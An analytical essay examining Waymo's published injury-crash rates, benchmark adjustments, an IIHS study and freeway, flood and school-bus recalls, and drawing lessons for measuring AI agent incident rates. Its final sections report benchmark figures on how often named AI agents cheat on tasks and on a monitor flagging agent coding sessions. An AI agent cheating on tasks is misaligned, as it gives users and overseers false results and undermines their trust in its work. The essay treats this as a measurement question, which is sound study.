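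Since September 2025, Waymo has had 89 injury crashes in 144 million miles, or 0.62 per million, which is 16% below the earlier rate. Because the counts are small, the true change could plausibly range from a fall of more than a third to a rise of about a tenth. The doubling of airbag crashes in early 2026 could easily be due to chance too. The data make it very unlikely that safety on these streets has become much worse, though they don't establish that it has improved.

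Subtraction also works only if Waymo leaves its earlier counts unchanged, and it sometimes revises them. Waymo's release notes (2025) describe a change in October 2024 that reclassified several earlier crashes as injury crashes because someone had reported an injury of unknown severity. A few such revisions would noticeably change the count for a quarter with 27 crashes.

Waymo's newer miles shifted toward cities where its injury rate had been higher. Phoenix, which had the lowest rate, accounted for 44% of the miles up to September 2025 but only 25% of those since, while Los Angeles, which had the highest, rose from 20% to 29%. If the four cities in the September release had each kept their earlier rates, their new miles would have produced about 106 injury crashes, but there were 82. Most of the difference came from the San Francisco Bay Area, where the rate fell from 0.88 per million miles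 on the earlier miles to 0.48 on the newer ones. Better software or a move to quieter streets within the Bay Area could explain this drop.

### How Waymo adjusts the human benchmark

Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and state mileage data for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by the share of Waymo's own miles driven there:

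benchmark = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Here wᵢ is area i's share of Waymo's miles and hᵢ is the human crash rate in that area. If Waymo's cars move to quieter streets, the driving gets easier and the benchmark falls.

The adjustment matters because taxi passengers mostly travel in dense districts, where human drivers crash more often. In data up to July 2024, it raised the injury benchmark by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 crashes per million miles. If that ratio still holds, the June 2026 reduction would be about 77% without the adjustment. Waymo also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Removing only that correction would make the reduction about 74%. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they increase the reported benefit.

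In the Bay Area, the injury benchmark fell from 7.91 in the September 2025 release to 6.71 in June 2026, while Waymo's reported reduction relative to that benchmark stayed at about 90%. This suggests that much of the fall in Waymo's own injury rate there came from driving on quieter streets.

That inference is less safe because Waymo seems to have revised the benchmark. Phoenix has had one crash with a serious injury or worse, and Waymo reported 89.50% fewer such crashes there than the human benchmark in both March and June. Each figure implies that human drivers would have had about 9.5 such crashes over the same distance. But Waymo drove another 11.6 million miles in Phoenix between the two releases, which should have added about 1.4 crashes to the human figure, so Waymo must have changed the benchmark or its calculation. Subtracting each release's benchmark count from the next gives a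 reduction of about 83% on the new miles in each of the last three periods, but that change makes this a rough estimate.

The average also combines very different cities.

| Area, to June 2026 | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
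| San Francisco Bay Area | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

The human rate varies more than threefold between these areas, while Waymo's varies less than twofold. Waymo's own rate per mile would therefore be a better starting point than the 82% for forecasting injuries in a new city. If Waymo grew mainly in places like Los Angeles, the percentage would fall even if its cars drove just as safely.

The comparison includes no city with much snow. The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day, although people crash more late at night. The newest cities are also missing, since Waymo waits until it has enough miles for a statistical comparison. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) counted 13 operating areas in November 2026, and the hub compares five. A problem caused by a new city's streets would therefore appear late in the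 published comparison. Atlanta gives some reassurance, because when it entered the comparison in March 2026, its injury rate was 86% below the local benchmark, though at 0.93 per million miles it was above Waymo's average.

CleanTechnica objected that the benchmark includes old cars without modern safety features. The hub cites a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, done with Waymo, that tested this objection over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles, so comparing it only with the newest vehicles makes little difference.

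Waymo's reported reduction in the most severe crashes rose from 90% to 95% between September 2025 and June 2026, as mileage more than doubled and the number of these crashes stayed at three. If such crashes were equally likely on every mile, there would be about a 10% chance of all three falling in the first 127 million miles. The latest count may also be too low, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" when it hasn't obtained the police report by publication. The rise to 95% is therefore weak evidence that serious crashes have become rarer.

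### An outside count

According to Quartz, critics have asked for more independent evaluation because much of the data comes from Waymo or its research partners. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published an independent evaluation, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

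The researchers started with the crash reports that companies must file with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which include scrapes that no ordinary driver would report. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads, which left 736 crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of these to the police, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

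On this measure, Waymo crashed 68% less often than human drivers in the same places. Its rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The agreement is reassuring because IIHS cleaned and coded the data itself, although it still relied on Waymo for the crash reports and mileage.

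An early crash rate in a new city may be a poor guide to how safe a system is there. The IIHS figure for Austin at the end of 2024, 4%, came from a small sample, and an operator relying on it might have concluded that the system did not suit the city. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin with 11 injury crashes. The two figures measure different kinds of crash, so they don't show that Waymo improved, but they show why the early figure was no reason for alarm.

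The study ends before most of Waymo's growth, so it doesn't show whether the rate has held since. IIHS President David Harkey warned that current crash data collection "isn't good enough" to continuously monitor driverless cars if their numbers grow greatly. The researchers had to clean the data extensively to produce one comparison, and they could do it only for the company that volunteers its mileage.

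### Freeways, floods and school buses

Freeways are the clearest new condition that Waymo has added, and its cars have repeatedly driven into construction zones there. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 such occasions. One car did so in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April, after passing signs that marked a ramp as closed. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software on 3,871 vehicles and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

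Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. All the cars run similar software, so a road closure that the software handles badly can lead several cars to make the same mistake in succession, while human drivers would make more varied mistakes. Thousands of agents running one model could also repeat the same mistake.

The update did not solve the problem. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The DMV said three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. Rivers's *Waymo Issues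 Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and failures to stay stopped for police hand signals.

None of this could have changed the 82% figure, because the hub's comparison covers only surface streets. Including freeways might not have changed it much either. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports Waymo's statement that the closed-lane problem in the November recall had caused no reported collisions or injuries. A car that drives at speed through a work zone without hitting anyone adds to the miles driven but not to the crash count. An injury rate can therefore stay flat while a dangerous behaviour spreads, until that behaviour causes a crash.

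The surface-street figure would be a poor forecast for freeways even if Waymo handled construction zones perfectly. Its cars have 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, and freeways have no ordinary intersections. Removing intersection crashes from both the Waymo and benchmark figures in the June comparison lowers the overall reduction from 82% to 73%.

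Waymo responded to floods by restricting where and when its cars drive. On 20 April 2026 an empty car detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood. These changes were apparently not enough. SFist (2026) reported that a month later Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

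The evidence on school buses is harder to interpret. Waymo cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing lights in Atlanta and Austin. In December 2025 the company issued a software recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to Wilson (2026) in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that, according to the regulator, most known incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said the new software was fully in place.

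Most of the incidents came after the fix, but so did most of the driving. Judging by the hub's figures, Waymo had driven roughly 8.6 million miles in Austin by mid-November 2025 and another 12.4 million by the following June. If the fix had done nothing, about 60% of incidents up to June would have come after it, and that share would have kept growing since. The majority is therefore consistent with the fix having no effect or a modest benefit, though it shows that the fix did not eliminate the incidents.

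### Why a list of incidents gives no rate

Waymo's injury crashes almost doubled in nine months, from 94 to 183, while the rate per mile fell. From the crash counts alone, the service would have seemed to be rapidly becoming more dangerous. Among Waymo's competitors, IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but neither company had published its mileage, so outsiders can't tell which had the higher crash rate per mile.

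A change in reporting rules can also change the number of reported incidents. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. The number of reports should have fallen even if every car drove as before. Waymo stopped comparing its rate of property-damage crashes with that of human drivers because no human benchmark follows the new rule.

Even when the denominator is known, the choice of what to count can make a rate appear to rise or fall. Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile and explains why it doesn't count injured people per mile. As its fleet grows, more crashes will involve two of its own cars. Such a crash injures the same number of people as one between a Waymo and another company's car, but the denominator includes the miles of both Waymo cars. The injury rate would therefore seem to improve as the fleet grew, even if each car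 crashed just as often. A company that runs agents in teams would see the same effect if it counted each incident once and divided by the number of agents.

Choosing a unit is harder for agents than for cars, because runs vary much more than miles do. If an agent does something harmful once in every 10,000 hours of work, the rate is about 0.0017% per run for ten-minute runs and about 0.1% for ten-hour runs. A developer whose customers switched from ten-minute to ten-hour runs would see incidents per run rise sixtyfold, even though the agent was no more dangerous in any given hour.

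### Rates for AI agents

No AI developer appears to publish incidents and total use for its agents every few months, as Waymo does on its hub. Tests offer a partial substitute. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

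These rates come from scenarios that Gray Swan chose, presumably because they give agents an opening to cheat. If only one in a thousand real jobs offered a similar opening, Fable 5.2 would cheat in about 41 of every million jobs. The averages also don't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. If every scenario has the same number of runs, a rate of 4.1% could mean that the model cheats occasionally in all 25 or almost always in one. In the second case, a customer's risk would depend almost entirely on whether their work resembled that scenario.

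The differences between models are more informative than the rates themselves. The worst model cheated about 78 times as often as the best, and one of Google's two models cheated nearly eight times as often as the other. A company that expands its service by switching to a cheaper model could change its incident rate far more than Waymo's crash rate changed in any of its new cities.

OpenAI's replay of employees' coding sessions comes closest to measuring a rate in real use. The monitor flagged about 0.06% of GPT-6 Astra's sessions, but that rate covers only one company's staff and excludes any incidents the monitor missed. Waymo's injury count is less likely to miss incidents, because injured people usually report their injuries. An agent's mistake may go unnoticed for months, and wider deployment may bring in users who are less likely to notice it.

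### Staged expansion or a careful choice of conditions

Waymo attributes its record to scaling its service "incrementally and deliberately" (Waymo, 2024), and it requires each software release to meet set criteria before carrying passengers. It argues that good results on the road confirm the process and make similar results likely in new areas. Results from the newest miles support this for surface streets in large, warm cities. The injury rate held steady as driving shifted towards Los Angeles, and Atlanta's results fitted the pattern once Waymo had driven enough miles there.

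One objection is that Waymo expanded only into conditions it could already handle. Analysts cited by Quartz note that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. When Waymo handled conditions badly, it withdrew from them, so the miles it would have driven there were not counted in the rate. A classifier that declines to answer hard questions keeps its error rate low in the same way.

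These two accounts are largely compatible, since staged expansion includes withdrawing from conditions where things go badly. The low rate holds for passengers who get a ride, but it does not predict the rate in conditions Waymo has excluded. Freeways are the best evidence that those conditions can be much harder, though Waymo hasn't published a crash rate for freeways, so how much harder is unknown.

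If a tenth of Waymo's miles moved to conditions in which its cars crashed at the human benchmark rate, the overall cut in injury crashes would fall from 82% to roughly 74%, which is still a large benefit. If the cars crashed at five times the human rate in those conditions, the cut would fall to about 34%, less than half the current figure.

AI developers can also expand deployment in stages, by limiting which customers, tools and permissions an agent gets, but they have less control over the conditions it operates in. Waymo decides which streets its cars may use and can change the map for the whole fleet within a day, as it did after the flood. When an agent has access to a customer's files and email, any message may contain a new kind of task, and the developer may have no category for that task until something has gone wrong.
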